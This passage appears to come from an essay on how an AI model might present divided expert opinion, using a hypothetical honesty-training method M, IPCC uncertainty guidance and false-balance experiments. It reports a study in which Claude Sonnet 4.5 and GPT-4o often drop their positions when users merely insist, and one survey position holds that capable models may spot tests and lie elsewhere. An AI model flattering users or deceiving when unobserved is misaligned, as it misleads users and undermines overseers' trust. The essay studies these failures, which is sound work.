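| There is intelligent life elsewhere in our galaxy | Limited | Unclear | Yes, because of public support |
| Position E: models above a certain size cannot lie | Limited | Low | No |

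The two match only roughly. The IPCC looks at agreement in the scientific literature, so the public's belief in aliens doesn't count on its grid. Sorensen and colleagues also treat either of their two grounds as sufficient because they are deciding what to include, whereas IPCC authors weigh both ratings together to decide how firmly to state a finding. An assistant has to decide both what to include and how firmly to state it.

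Mastrandrea and colleagues generally consider evidence most robust when several independent lines of it are consistent. If most supporters of A rely on the same few tests, their number raises the rating for agreement but not for evidence. In medicine, the GRADE system for rating evidence also considers indirectness, the gap between what the studies tested and what the reader wants to know. Indirectness is the main weakness of the evidence on M, which all comes from today's models.

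An author who follows the IPCC guidance strictly would probably give no probability for M. When something is poorly known or nobody can measure it, the guidance is to give the two ratings and explain what the outcome depends on. I think an assistant should still offer a rough probability, because a researcher who has to pick a project will use some estimate anyway, and a stated one is easier to criticize.

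The 2010 guidance still seems to be in force. IPCC's *Background material* (2026) cites it as the basis for the confidence statements in IPCC reports, though a steering committee wrote that document for two workshops in February and the panel has not endorsed it. *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) mentions complaints that authors applied the guidance inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales are unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026), by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues including Mastrandrea, proposes basing confidence statements on systematic reviews.

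For its special report on cities, the IPCC lets authors use AI for tasks such as searching and translation, but not to draw scientific conclusions or write the assessment. An assistant that rates the evidence on M is doing work that the IPCC reserves for people, so it should at least give the reason for each rating.

### What readers conclude from a balanced report

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree. This happened even when the consensus view appeared beside it, and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. Participants who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence did not lower their estimates, and their beliefs moved towards the consensus.

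*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) found that giving people exact figures on expert opinion doesn't fully prevent this distortion. One experiment used the Chicago panel of economists that researchers later compared with language models. Each of 393 Americans read one of four economic statements and saw what percentage of the economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

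Nearly all the economists agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% thought that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. Participants who read the opposing comments perceived less agreement on these statements than those who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Showing the percentages before rather than after the comments did not change how much agreement participants perceived.

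The economists were divided on the other two statements, and the comments changed little. For instance, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

Koehler saw the same pattern with film reviews. Participants who saw only the number of good, mixed and bad reviews estimated the scores of well-reviewed films at 89 out of 100 on average. Those who also read the best and worst reviews estimated them at 84. Both groups gave estimates of about 54 for films that had divided the critics. In two similar experiments, the gap between the groups for well-reviewed films was only about two points.

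These results are compatible with Imundo and Rapp's. Everyone in Koehler's experiments saw the figures, so the figures may have greatly reduced the distortion without eliminating it. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) likewise found that showing how expert opinion is divided removed some of the uncertainty readers perceived.

For open questions this is fairly good news, because specialists on M are divided and readers are supposed to notice that. A sentence in favor of each position probably does little harm if the numbers are beside it. The risk is greater if the answer pairs A with D, which 55 and 3 specialists hold. (Koehler's participants were also members of the public who earned 25 cents for a short online task, and researchers reading about their own field may be more careful.)

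The order of the positions can also affect readers' judgments. Koehler's participants rated the case for basing policy on the experts' view at 3.25 out of 5 when the supportive comment came first, compared with 2.87 when it came second. An assistant should therefore order positions by a simple rule, such as the number of specialists who hold them, rather than by its own preference.

Words for probabilities cause other problems. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" means anything from 0 to 33%, so it covers both a 2% and a 30% chance that M will fail. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers may interpret such words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. A hospital and a company that makes a recipe assistant could therefore interpret "M is unlikely to fail" differently.

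Numbers avoid much of this, but framing still affects how people read them. People react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest considering both forms. An answer that gives a probability for every position on M automatically includes both.

### When the user pushes back

A good first answer is of limited use if the assistant abandons it as soon as the user objects. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that an assistant can seem pluralistic overall while agreeing with each person it talks to. If all 100 specialists tell an assistant what they think about M and it agrees with each of them, its answers match the distribution of opinion perfectly, but no specialist has heard an objection.

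They propose three behaviors to prevent this:

1. Scoping: the assistant marks the limits of any view it expresses. A stock disclaimer such as "I'm an AI" doesn't count.
2. Signalling: when the user's view conflicts with the evidence or with other reasonable views, the assistant names the conflict.
3. Repair: the assistant changes its position because of new evidence, a new argument or a consideration it had missed, and not because the user insists.

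To test current models, Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 short conversations about subjects such as health, money and work. In each one, the user makes a claim and asks for guidance, then insists on the claim without giving a new reason. They used all 198 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. Three annotators from outside the team judged the replies.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
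| Second replies that moved towards the user's view | 73% | 81% |
| Revisions that gave a good new reason | 18% | 11% |
| Revisions that simply gave in | 49% | 62% |

The remaining revisions were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated the limits of a view in 25% of its first replies but only 12% of its second ones.

The paper also combines the three behaviors into a score from 0 to 1, but the published averages are hard to trust. The formula gives a second reply 0 unless it marks the limits of its view. Only 11.6% of Claude's second replies did so, so its average couldn't be higher than 0.116, but the paper reports 0.21. Either the formula or one of the numbers must be wrong, and the separate percentages are probably more reliable.

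The models may also have done better than the percentages suggest. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, and moving towards a correct claim isn't necessarily a fault. The annotators had to classify unclear revisions as giving in, so the true share of well-reasoned revisions could be higher. The paper calls its figure for that share an upper bound, which seems backwards. Both models are also old now.

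Scores were highest on factual questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, where the models sometimes kept their position because of the evidence. I doubt this applies to open research questions, where the evidence can't show that the user is wrong.

If a user replies that they have worked on M for three years and are sure it will work, the assistant has learned almost nothing about M and should keep its estimate. If they describe an unpublished test on a larger model, the assistant should change its estimate and explain that the test is the reason.

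### A model answer for method M

The answer below separates the 60 specialists who have worked on honesty training from the 40 generalists. The survey date and the evidence are invented.

> Nobody knows yet whether M will work on more capable models, and all the evidence comes from today's models. In a June 2026 survey of 60 specialists who had worked on honesty training, 30 expected M to need changes because its effect weakens in the largest models tested. Another 15 expected it to work as it stands because it has passed every published test. Twelve expected it to fail because more capable models may recognize tests and lie elsewhere, and three expected it to work better than it does now because more capable models may grasp what honesty requires. Another 40 language model researchers all expected M to work as it stands, but most cited the same few tests. My rough estimates are 40% that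 M will need changes, 30% that it will work as it stands, 20% that it will fail, and 5% that it will work better, with the remaining 5% for something not listed. If a model ten times larger lied in a blind test, I would put failure at about 50%.

The last figure comes from Bayes' theorem, using the same invented likelihoods as the earlier example and a 20% chance of the result under "something not listed".

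| | Model answer | Overton-pluralistic answer | One answer sampled from the 60 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | All four | All four | One |
| Support | Numbers, date and population | Not required | Visible only across many conversations |
| Probability of each position | Yes, as the assistant's estimate | Not required | No |
| What would change the answer | One named finding | Not required | No |
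| Length | About 150 words | About 70 words | About 12 words |

The opening and the list, without the numbers, are the Overton-pluralistic answer. That answer would give the most words to the position that M will work better, which only three specialists hold. Making each entry's length proportional to its support would not be a good fix, because this position would get one word for every ten on the need for changes. Numbers can show the difference in support and still leave room to explain the argument for it.

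The sampled answer is the easiest to read, but four in five of its users would never hear that M might fail.

The model answer takes about 20 seconds longer to read than the Overton-pluralistic answer. That is little extra time for someone choosing a research project, but too much for someone who asks about M in passing. An assistant could give the second person one sentence, such as "Specialists are divided, and half of those who have worked on honesty training expect M to need changes," and offer the rest on request.

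Collecting data on how many specialists hold each position is the larger burden. If a field has 50 open questions and each takes ten minutes to answer carefully, a survey covering all of them takes more than eight hours of every specialist's time. Most questions will therefore have no survey. For those, the assistant should say that nobody has surveyed specialists and leave out the shares rather than guess them. It can still give the positions and the evidence for each.

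The estimates need a track record, which is even harder to get. Suppose an assistant gives many positions a 20% chance, but only 12% of them turn out to be true. It would take roughly 100 such positions with known outcomes to distinguish this error from chance, and open research questions can take years to settle. Shorter-term predictions, such as whether M will pass the next published test, would provide a record sooner, though an assistant that makes them accurately may still misjudge the larger question.

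If a whole field consults the same assistant, opinions could also become less varied, because everyone starts from the same estimates. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups of authors similarly tend to converge on a view that someone has expressed and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. An assistant could likewise offer to hide its estimates until the user has entered theirs.
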